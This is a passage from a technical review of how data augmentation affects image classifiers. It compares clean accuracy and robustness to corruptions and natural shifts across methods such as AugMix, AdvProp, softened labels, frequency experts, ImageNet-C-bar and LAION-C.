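A network trained with augmentation may stop using features that help on clean images. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had been trained with AugMix on ImageNet-100. Fine-tuning with Gaussian noise and blur lowered its clean accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8% and raised its corruption accuracy from 59.1% to 67.5%. Fine-tuning with contrast changes left clean accuracy at 88.2% and raised corruption accuracy to 60.9%. Fine detail is useful in clean images, and noise and blur make it unreliable, while contrast changes leave it in place.

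Contrast changes also improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness, whereas the random low-frequency noise that Yin and colleagues modeled on fog had reduced accuracy on fog. This difference fits the idea that a useful low-frequency augmentation has to change the photograph's own low-frequency components instead of adding unrelated ones.

A small network, or one that trains only briefly, may also fail to learn clean and augmented images equally well. Patch Gaussian, for example, lowered clean accuracy more in ResNet-50 than in the much deeper ResNet-200. The two PRIME results on ImageNet suggest that training time matters too. Adding more distorted copies doesn't seem to harm clean accuracy in itself. When Modas and colleagues varied the number of PRIME versions stored for each image, it stayed near 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet-100.

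Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to batch normalization, because clean and augmented images can have different feature statistics. Suppose a channel has mean 1 on clean images and mean 3 on augmented ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. An even mixture has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.41, so normalization turns an average clean value into −0.71 instead of 0. Later layers then receive two clusters of features instead of one.

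Finally, a strong distortion can make the label wrong. If a patch of noise covers the whole dog in an image, the network learns to label noise as "dog".

### Correct labels can still raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that clean error can rise because of a lack of data, even when every label is correct and the model can represent the true answer exactly.

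Their example is a linear model with three inputs, $y = \theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3$. Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure picks the one with the smallest norm. Suppose the true parameters are (1, 0, 1):

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The smallest parameters that fit it are (0, 0, 1). The first parameter is wrong by 1 and the other two are right.
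2. Augmentation adds the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1. Now $\theta_1+\theta_2$ must equal 1, and the smallest solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first parameter has improved, but the second is now wrong by 0.5.
3. In the test data, each squared parameter error counts in proportion to how much its input varies. Let these weights be $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$. The test error was $1 \times 1^2 = 1$ before augmentation and is $1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75$ after it.

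In general, for $\theta_1+\theta_2 > 0$, adding this example raises the error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the true values. With the numbers above, this means $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$.

For any number of inputs, let $v$ be the change that augmentation makes to the parameters, $w$ the error that remains, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The reduction in test error is

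$$v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v .$$

The first term measures the benefit of fitting the new examples and is never negative. The second can be negative, because fitting them may increase the error in other directions. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, which add up to −1.75, or 1 − 2.75. The error can't rise if the examples together determine all the parameters, as they would here with another example at (1, 0, 0).

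If this explanation also holds for neural networks, more data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training did shrink as the number of labeled images grew. An inherent conflict between clean accuracy and robustness would remain regardless of the number of images.

Raghunathan and colleagues therefore recommend robust self-training. A network trained in the ordinary way labels a large set of unlabeled images, and a second network trains adversarially on these and the original labeled images. They prove that in linear regression without label noise, and with unlimited unlabeled data, this method never has higher clean error than ordinary training.

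Self-training with 500,000 extra images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained Wide ResNet from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Without adversarial training, clean accuracy was 95.2%, or 96.4% with self-training on the same extra images. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points when both networks used the extra images, compared with 7.9 points when neither did. Self-training also helped with random rotations and shifts, where clean accuracy was 94.6% with ordinary training, 95.1% with the augmentation and 95.8% with both the augmentation and self-training. These experiments did not include noise, fog or other corruptions.

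### Clean images and the consistency loss

The simplest remedy is to leave some training images unaltered. If a fraction $q$ of each batch is augmented, the average loss is

$$(1-q)\,L(f(x),y) + q\,L(f(t(x)),y).$$

In training with strong Gaussian noise, leaving half of each batch clean ($q = 0.5$) kept most of the clean accuracy. AugMix and PRIME also blend the original image into each augmented one. The original has an average weight of one half in AugMix and one quarter in PRIME.

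AugMix has a further safeguard, because its classification loss uses only the original image. Two augmented versions enter through the consistency loss. Let $p_0$ be the predicted class probabilities for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the augmented versions, and $M$ the average of all three. Hendrycks and colleagues minimize

$$L(p_0,y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\Vert\,M).$$

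This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three predictions agree, and it can't grow without limit.

Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for the original image, 0.9 for the first augmented version and 0.3 for the second. The average is 0.7, the KL terms are 0.116, 0.116 and 0.339, and their mean, the divergence, is 0.19. AugMix multiplies the divergence by $\lambda = 12$, which gives a consistency term of about 2.3. The classification loss is only 0.1, so almost all of the total loss comes from disagreement between the predictions.

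Hendrycks and colleagues report that one augmented version worked less well than two, and that a third added little. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) applies the same loss, with the same weight, to vision transformers.

The consistency loss improves robustness more reliably than it protects clean accuracy. AugMix usually raises both, but adding the loss to PRIME on ImageNet-100 raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.8 points and lowered it on clean images by 1.2. A badly distorted image can still do harm because the network has to give it the same prediction as the original.

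### Separate normalization and final fine-tuning

AdvProp, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, gives clean and adversarial images separate batch-normalization layers:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalization layers.
2. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main normalization layers and the attacked batch with the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights. All other layers are common to both batches.
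4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

In the example with means of 1 and 3, an average clean value now becomes 0, and so does an average adversarial one.

AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2% and lowered its mCE by 6.5 points to 52.9. Clean accuracy rose by at least 0.6 points for networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 and by at most 0.4 for smaller ones, which supports the idea that small networks lack the capacity to learn both kinds of image. Xie and colleagues tried several attack strengths and reported the best result for each network, so the smallest gains may be partly due to selection.

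This result is for adversarial images. Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation uses the same design for images with added waves, but its ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization layers.

Xie and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, training a network on adversarial images for 175 epochs and then on clean ones for the remaining epochs. This raised EfficientNet-B3's clean accuracy from 78.2% to 81.5%, just below the 81.7% from ordinary training. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above ordinary training. Xie and colleagues suggest that the final stage partly overwrites what the network learned from adversarial images. This is consistent with the results of Geirhos and colleagues, whose fine-tuned network lost more than half of its robustness gain from stylization.

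### Labels that depend on distortion strength

If a strong distortion makes the label doubtful, the program can lower the label's confidence. Soft augmentation, a 2023 method, did this for random crops. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, extended it to noise, random erasing and TrivialAugment. The correct class gets the confidence $1-\alpha$, and the other classes share $\alpha$ equally. One of their rules is

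$$\alpha(\phi) = \phi^k\,(1-p_{\min}),$$

where $\phi$ is the strength of the distortion between 0 and 1, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest confidence allowed. With $k=2$, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\phi=0.5$, the correct class gets 0.775 and each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes gets 0.025. Other rules follow the accuracy of people, or of another network, on images with the same distortion.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a Wide ResNet-28-4, with ordinary labels and then softened ones. Each figure is the average of five runs.

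| Augmentation | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 73.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 91.7 → 91.8 | 83.3 → 83.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 94.3 → 94.8 | 81.4 → 82.7 |
| Random erasing | 94.9 → 95.0 | 74.2 → 74.3 |
| Random crops | 95.1 → 96.0 | 73.4 → 71.9 |
| TrivialAugment, labels softened down to chance | 96.6 → 96.4 | 87.1 → 85.4 |

Softened labels raised clean accuracy most with random crops, but they also lowered corruption accuracy there. Patch Gaussian improved on both measures. Results with Gaussian noise hardly changed, but the softening rule barely altered the labels in that case. If the stated noise level of 0.1 is a standard deviation, even the strongest noise lowered the label's confidence by less than 1%. For the noise patches, the reduction could reach 26%. The Gaussian result is therefore weak evidence on whether softened labels could reduce the loss of clean accuracy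 from strong noise.

Siedel and colleagues found that softening raised clean accuracy for individual TrivialAugment operations, but as they combined more operations in training, the gain vanished and then became a loss, especially on corrupted images. Softening only the three operations that had benefited most didn't help either. A gentler rule, which never lowered confidence below 0.7, gave 96.8% accuracy on clean images, an improvement within the variation between runs.

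They conclude that diverse distortions regularize the network enough without softened labels. Softening the labels too much may also keep the network from learning to ignore a distortion.

### High- and low-frequency experts

Saikia and colleagues train two networks. One trains with noise and blur to become an expert on high-frequency corruptions, and the other trains with contrast changes to become an expert on low-frequency corruptions. At test time, the method averages the two networks' predictions.

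The high-frequency expert also has a penalty on the total variation of its first layer's output. For a feature channel $x$, this is

$$\sum_{m,n} \Big( \big|x[m+1,n]-x[m,n]\big| + \big|x[m,n+1]-x[m,n]\big| \Big) .$$

The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Penalizing total variation therefore favors smooth features that react less to grain.

The table gives ResNet-18 accuracy on ImageNet-100, calculated from the published errors. All the networks first trained with AugMix.

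| Networks | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency expert alone | 88.2 | 60.9 |
| High-frequency expert alone | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| Two AugMix networks | 89.1 | 60.9 |
| Two networks fine-tuned on noise, blur and contrast | 89.0 | 71.0 |
| Two experts without the penalty | 88.6 | 71.6 |
| Two experts with the penalty | 88.3 | 74.1 |

Averaging the two experts recovers the 4.2 points of clean accuracy that the high-frequency expert lacks, and the pair is more robust than either expert alone. But two identical networks trained on all three distortions do almost as well. Without the total-variation penalty, the specialized experts score 0.6 points higher than the identical networks on corrupted images and 0.4 points lower on clean ones. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which Saikia and colleagues did not test in a pair of identical networks.

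The experiments on the full ImageNet started with ResNet-50 networks trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. An ordinary pair of these networks had 76.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 51.9, while the two experts had 77.3% and 47.9. The experts' mCE is flattering because their fine-tuning used Gaussian noise and contrast, which are both test corruptions. A pair trained with the penalty but not fine-tuned on noise or contrast reached 76.4% and 49.7, still better than the ordinary pair on both measures.

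### *Suppress and Diversify* and other recent methods

*Suppress and Diversify* changes the network's filters early in training instead of changing the images. It rates a filter as robust if its output changes little when the input is corrupted. For a filter $P$ and a corruption $h$, the analysis measures

$$\frac{\lVert P(x)-P(h(x))\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert},$$

where a lower value is better. The method then works as follows:

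1. After each of the first few epochs, compare the outputs of the network's first stage on clean and corrupted images. Store the set of filters with the best score, which combines the similarity of the outputs with a bonus for later epochs.
2. Keep the more robust half of the stored filters.
3. Replace the other half with altered copies of the robust ones, made by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing them.
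4. Continue with ordinary training.

The table gives ImageNet results without and with the method.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern training recipe | 84.0 → 82.9 | 53.6 → 50.7 |
| MobileNetV2, modern training recipe | 72.1 → 72.5 | 86.1 → 78.5 |

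The method improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy by one to two points for most of the ImageNet networks, a trade-off the paper acknowledges. An ensemble brings the plain ResNet-50's clean accuracy back to 75.6%, but it seems to be used only on the clean images. If so, the clean and corrupted scores come from different predictors. The AugMix baseline is also weak. Even with the method added, its mCE is 68.1, worse than the original AugMix network's 65.3.

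The same paper compares several recent alternatives by their accuracy on ImageNet-C. The baseline reached 39.2%, and *Suppress and Diversify* reached 42.7%, or 46.3% with stronger augmentation. EWS, a 2022 fine-tuning method that uses knowledge distillation to improve the less robust parts of a network, reached 40.6%. DAMP (2024) and DST (2025), which adjust the weights during training, reached 41.4% and 38.7%. AdaSAP, a 2024 pruning method, reached 43.3% with an improved training recipe. Some of these figures come from the original papers and others from new implementations, so small differences mean little. The comparison omits clean accuracy, so it doesn't show which method loses the least of it.

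### Equal training budgets

A remedy can look better than it is if its network gets more training than the baseline. The comparisons differ in this respect:

| Remedy | Extra training work | Equal budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Half-clean batches | none, since clean images replace augmented ones | yes |
| Softened labels | none, with 300 epochs for every network | yes |
| *Suppress and Diversify* | about 0.01% in the few epochs that use it | practically |
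| Frequency experts, ImageNet-100 | little, compared with two networks fine-tuned on the same distortions | roughly |
| Frequency experts, ImageNet | fine-tuning that the ordinary pair did not get | no |
| Final fine-tuning on clean images | attacks on every image in the first 175 epochs | in epochs only |
| Consistency loss | three versions of every image | no |
| Auxiliary normalization (AdvProp) | two versions of every image, plus up to five attack steps | no |
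| Robust self-training | 500,000 extra images | only against other self-trained networks |

The experts also need twice the computation at test time. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tries to reduce the computation the attacks need while keeping AdvProp's benefits.

Extra computation can make a real difference, as it did for the AugMix network that Vaish and colleagues trained for twice as long.

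## Which real and synthetic shifts the gains carry over to

Most of the gains so far are on ImageNet-C or its CIFAR versions. A network that does well there may have become robust in general, or its training images may have looked like the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie developed a way to tell these two explanations apart.

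### Measuring similarity between augmentations and corruptions

In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, each network trained with one basic image operation, and several altered copies of each photograph were overlaid, as in AugMix. No network trained on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric operations still did much better on motion-blurred images than an ordinary network, while those trained with color operations did not. Overlaid shifted copies look blurred, so the networks trained with geometric operations had still seen images that resemble motion blur.

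To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe a transformation $t$ by its average effect on the features of an ordinary trained network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big],$$

where $\hat f$ is the output of the last hidden layer. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert .$$

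$A$ contains 100,000 random draws from the augmentation method, and the average is over 100 random draws of the corruption. The distance is small if at least one draw in $A$ has nearly the same effect as the average corruption.

A second experiment shows why the measure uses the closest draw. Networks were trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested on impulse noise. Error and the minimal distance both stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training had fallen almost to zero, while the distance between the two averages grew steadily as that share fell. A few similar training images are apparently enough for a network to learn to handle a corruption.

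Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 subsets of nine operations used in AugMix. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means identical order. Adding solarize, which inverts part of an image's brightness range, brought a method closer to impulse noise, and adding horizontal shifts brought it closer to motion blur. Patch Gaussian was close to glass blur as well as to noise, because glass blur shuffles nearby pixels. The measure failed on brightness and did not predict AutoAugment's error on fog.

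### Gains on dissimilar corruptions

If augmentations help because they resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble those. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in a feature space, while matching ImageNet-C's average difficulty for an ordinary network. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results of any augmentation. The new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, plasma noise, stripes of a single frequency, and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image.

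The table gives ResNet-50 errors in percent, with the corruptions applied in memory. The gains are calculated from these errors.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
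| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise (ANT 3x3) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new set, every method still beats standard training, but by less than on ImageNet-C. AugMix and DeepAugment keep almost 60% of their gains, about the same share as PRIME keeps in its own paper's tests. Learned noise keeps 41%, stylization a third and Patch Gaussian an eighth. Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C but differ by four points on the new set.

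The standard network does equally well on the new corruptions and on ImageNet-C, so the new ones are not harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, including a transformer and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs. These models' errors were between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on the new set than on ImageNet-C.

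The results for individual corruptions make even the remaining gains look narrow. For DeepAugment with AugMix, about 85% of the improvement comes from three of the ten corruptions:

- scattered dark pixels, called blue-noise samples (68.6% to 34.9% error),
- single-frequency stripes (79.0% to 48.0%), and
- concentric sine waves (84.7% to 69.7%).

On the other seven, error fell by an average of two points, but by only 0.2 with DeepAugment alone. The gains thus carry over mostly to added dots and waves. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue-noise samples resemble impulse noise, so their distance measure may have misclassified them as dissimilar. Without these samples and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be no better than standard training.

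They compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten augmentation operations and 15 corruptions, so they recommend holding out a further set of corruptions unlike those in the test set. ImageNet-C's tuning corruptions are too similar to the test corruptions to serve this purpose. For training, the results support using a broad collection of operations, because adding dissimilar ones does little harm and each may help with a whole family of related corruptions.

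### Drawings, blurry photographs, storefronts and clothes

Synthetic corruptions may be a poor substitute for real-world changes. Taori and colleagues argued in 2020 that robustness to such corruptions is largely unrelated to robustness to natural shifts. They relied on ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure as the original, and on which classifiers lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy. They concluded that augmentation does not significantly reduce such losses, but that pretraining and higher clean accuracy help.

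Hendrycks and colleagues disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which also introduced DeepAugment. They collected several natural test sets, including two for networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as toys and embroideries, a kind of image that ImageNet had excluded. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that they found on Flickr by searching for class names with the word "blurry".

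The table shows ResNet-50 error rates in percent. The first column covers ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, and the third shows the average error across ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Stylized images | 8.9 | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 |
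| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 74 | 71.6 |
| Pretraining on ten times as many labeled images | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |

Augmentation helps on both natural test sets, and the methods rank in almost the same order on real blur as on synthetic blur. The gains are smaller on real blur, where AugMix, DeepAugment and their combination lower the error by only a third to a half as much as on synthetic blur. The real-blur set has 1,000 photographs, so differences of about a point between methods could be due to chance.

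On ImageNet-R, pretraining on ten times as many labeled images lowered the error by only 1.1 points. A larger network, ResNet-152, had an error of 58.7%, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. Pretraining on a billion Instagram photographs cut a ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram is full of artistic renditions, so the network may already have seen images like those in ImageNet-R.

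Results on the two other natural test sets gave no such support. For the first, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognize 20 types of business from Google Street View images of storefronts. All training images were taken in North America in 2019 with one camera system. A standard ResNet-50 had 27.2% error on similar images and 28.6% on images from an older camera, but 56.7% on storefronts in France.

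DeepAugment raised the error to 30.5% on storefront images similar to the training images and to 59.1% on images from France. Stylization raised the two errors to 29.9% and 59.3%, while AugMix lowered them slightly, to 26.6% and 55.4%. With every training method, error was 28.6 to 29.5 points higher on the French images. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, and none of these augmentations imitates those differences.

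The second set contains clothing photographs that differ from the training images in garment size, viewpoint, zoom or occlusion. Standard training gave a mean average precision of 77.6% on ordinary test images and 55.1% on the changed ones. AugMix raised these to 80.4% and 57.3%, so it improved recognition overall but not robustness to the change. Training with stylized images or DeepAugment gave the same pattern.

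ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because they are hard for a ResNet-50 to classify. DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on it from 2.2% to 3.9%, while pretraining on more labeled images raised it to 11.4%.

Hendrycks and colleagues show that augmentation can help with some natural changes, but their results also confirm part of Taori and colleagues' skepticism. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains should carry over when the natural change resembles something in the training augmentations. This could reconcile the two studies, which used different natural changes. Stylization, DeepAugment and AugMix alter texture, color and fine detail. Renditions differ from photographs in texture and color, and blurry photographs lack fine detail. A French pharmacy or a garment seen close up differs in content instead.

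ImageNetV2 is also a weak test of augmentation, because its images are ordinary photographs with no deliberate change in texture or sharpness. Other researchers found statistical biases in how it was put together, and estimated that correcting for them leaves only 3.6 points of the accuracy loss.

### Whether shape or frequency bias predicts generalization

If all these tests measured one underlying property, a single bias in how networks process images might predict the results. The earlier dispute over shape bias mainly concerned corruptions. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested several biases on a wider range of shifts.

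Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without outside data. The networks differed only in their training, which used various augmentations, adversarial attacks of several sizes, contrastive learning and modern recipes. Earlier studies had often mixed architectures or copied scores from papers that prepared the test images differently, so Gavrikov and Keuper reran every test on one system.

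For each network, they measured the shape bias, the width and position of the frequency channel that Subramanian and colleagues defined, and two frequency biases. For the high-frequency bias, they kept only the highest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of each image's spectrum, divided the accuracy on these images by clean accuracy, and averaged the four ratios. They calculated the low-frequency bias the same way, using the lowest frequencies. They compared these biases with accuracy on four groups of tests (ordinary images, corrupted or difficult ones, renditions and sketches, and adversarial attacks).

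No single bias predicted accuracy on all four groups. Networks with a stronger shape bias were clearly less accurate on ordinary images. Many correlations held only for adversarially trained networks, or differed between those and the other networks. This helps explain why earlier studies of a single kind of training found strong relationships.

Gavrikov and Keuper were surprised to find a correlation between high-frequency bias and generalization, which complicates the case for methods that push networks toward low frequencies. But they measured how well a network can use fine detail when the image contains nothing else, not how easily added noise disturbs the network. The two can differ, as they did for Patch Gaussian. A network may generalize best if it can use fine detail without depending on it, although a correlation across 48 networks can't establish this.

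Scores on most of the test sets correlated with one another, except those on Stylized-ImageNet and adversarial attacks. An ImageNet-C score is therefore some indication of other kinds of robustness, though none of the measured biases explains the correlation.

### A theoretical condition

Yoo and Yoon, in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2026), look for a general condition under which augmentation improves robustness. A flat minimum is a setting of the network's weights at which the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. Their condition is that, for some radius $\gamma > 0$,

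$$p(x+\delta \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \gamma,$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the augmented versions of image $x$. In other words, every image within a small distance of the original could turn up in training. The augmentation must also leave the label correct, and methods such as Mixup that combine labels are excluded.

The argument has three steps:

1. A small change to the input has the same effect on the network's output as some small change to its weights, so $f(x+\delta;\theta) = f(x;\theta+\Delta)$. How large $\Delta$ has to be depends on how strongly the output reacts to the input and to the weights.
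2. Suppose the network reaches zero loss on all augmented images. The loss is then zero throughout the small ball around each photograph, and by the first step it is also zero for all weights within some distance of $\theta$. The least flat solution with augmentation is therefore at least as flat as the least flat one without it.
3. Flatness gives an upper limit on the error $\mathcal{E}_T$ for a new kind of image:

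$$\mathcal{E}_T < \hat{\mathcal{E}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Div}(D,T) + C(\gamma).$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ is the loss on the augmented training images, $\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$ measures how much the new images differ from the ordinary ones, and $C$ is a complexity term that shrinks as $\gamma$ grows.

The limit is too loose to predict actual error rates. The middle term doesn't depend on the augmentation, and it approaches 1 when new images are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, as heavily corrupted images are. The formula then allows any error rate up to 100%. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a lower error. Gaussian noise, before clipping, satisfies the condition for every radius, yet training with it makes networks worse on fog.

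To test the theory, Yoo and Yoon measured how often each method produces images close to the original. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages. RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard operations, and StyleAug is a style-transfer method. CIFAR-10-C-bar is the CIFAR version of the dissimilar corruptions.

| Training | Augmented images within distance 0.5 | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C-bar error |
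|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| AugMix | 9.59 | 15.2 | 20.3 |
| RandAugment | 3.91 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| PixMix | 0.15 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 31.9 | 36.8 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 30.5 | 36.6 |

Only the three methods that produce some nearby images improve robustness; the other two produce almost none. Among those three, the number of nearby images predicts little about robustness, since PixMix produces about a sixtieth as many as AugMix and has the lowest errors.

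The distances also don't test the condition itself. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while AugMix makes at most a few dozen random choices per image. Its outputs therefore lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space around the photograph and can't fill a ball, however many of them are close to the photograph.

Yoo and Yoon's result for DeepAugment conflicts with that of Calian and colleagues, who found that it more than halved the CIFAR-10-C error. If Yoo and Yoon trained only on distorted images, without the usual clean ones, that could explain the difference.

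An earlier version of the study, Yoo and Yoon (2025), includes larger photographs, and some of its results fit the theory badly. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produced nearly equal shares of nearby images, but AugMix lowered the ImageNet-C error by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. On PACS, StyleAug gave the highest accuracy, 83.7% compared with 79.8% for standard training, although it had produced almost no nearby images on CIFAR or ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon describe their condition as sufficient, not necessary, so a method that works without it doesn't refute the theory. But these results make closeness to the original a poor guide for choosing an augmentation.

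### Transformers and models pretrained on web images

Transformers trained on ImageNet also gain from these augmentations, although on dissimilar corruptions PRIME's gain shrank more for a compact transformer than for ResNets. Models pretrained on web images are harder to test, because the usual rule that test corruptions must stay out of training can't be enforced. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large web collection of captioned images, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score high on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar corruptions.

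They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the image from tiles, each a different photograph of similar color.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the color channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
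- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each LAION-C distortion has five strengths, and models choose among 16 everyday classes. LAION-C's Fréchet inception distance from the web images is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give about 6%. The first three models are large transformers pretrained on large image collections. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, with a modern recipe. Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

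| Model or viewer | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C average | Mosaic | Glitched | Luminance | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| EVA02-L | 90.1 | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 40.6 |
| ViT-H (CLIP, LAION) | 88.6 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
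| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| Best person | | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

On average, the best models are more accurate than the best person, so their robustness can't come only from having seen the test corruptions. People still do slightly better on mosaics and glitched images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are from 2024, and newer systems may score higher.

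Some of the high scores may not reflect object recognition. Stickers hide 66% to 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use whatever background remains visible. The table does not isolate the effect of web-scale data either. The ResNet-50 trails EVA-G by 48 points on LAION-C and by only nine on clean images, but the two models also differ in size, architecture and image resolution.

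ImageNet-C remains useful for ranking models. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs had the same order on both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues also trained the ViT-H model further on ImageNet photographs with the six LAION-C distortions, to check that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images from the 16 classes fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They advise against training on LAION-C for any other purpose. The result shows that augmentation can still greatly improve a web-pretrained model when it uses the same distortions as the test. They did not test whether such a model also gains from augmentations that differ from the test distortions, such as noise, stylization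 or spectrum edits.

Training methods may still matter, judging by one comparison among their models. A mid-sized transformer reached 47.1% on LAION-C after training with strong augmentation and regularization on ImageNet-21K, a larger labeled collection. A transformer of similar size pretrained on LAION reached 36.4%, but it divides images into patches twice as wide, which may account for some or all of the gap.
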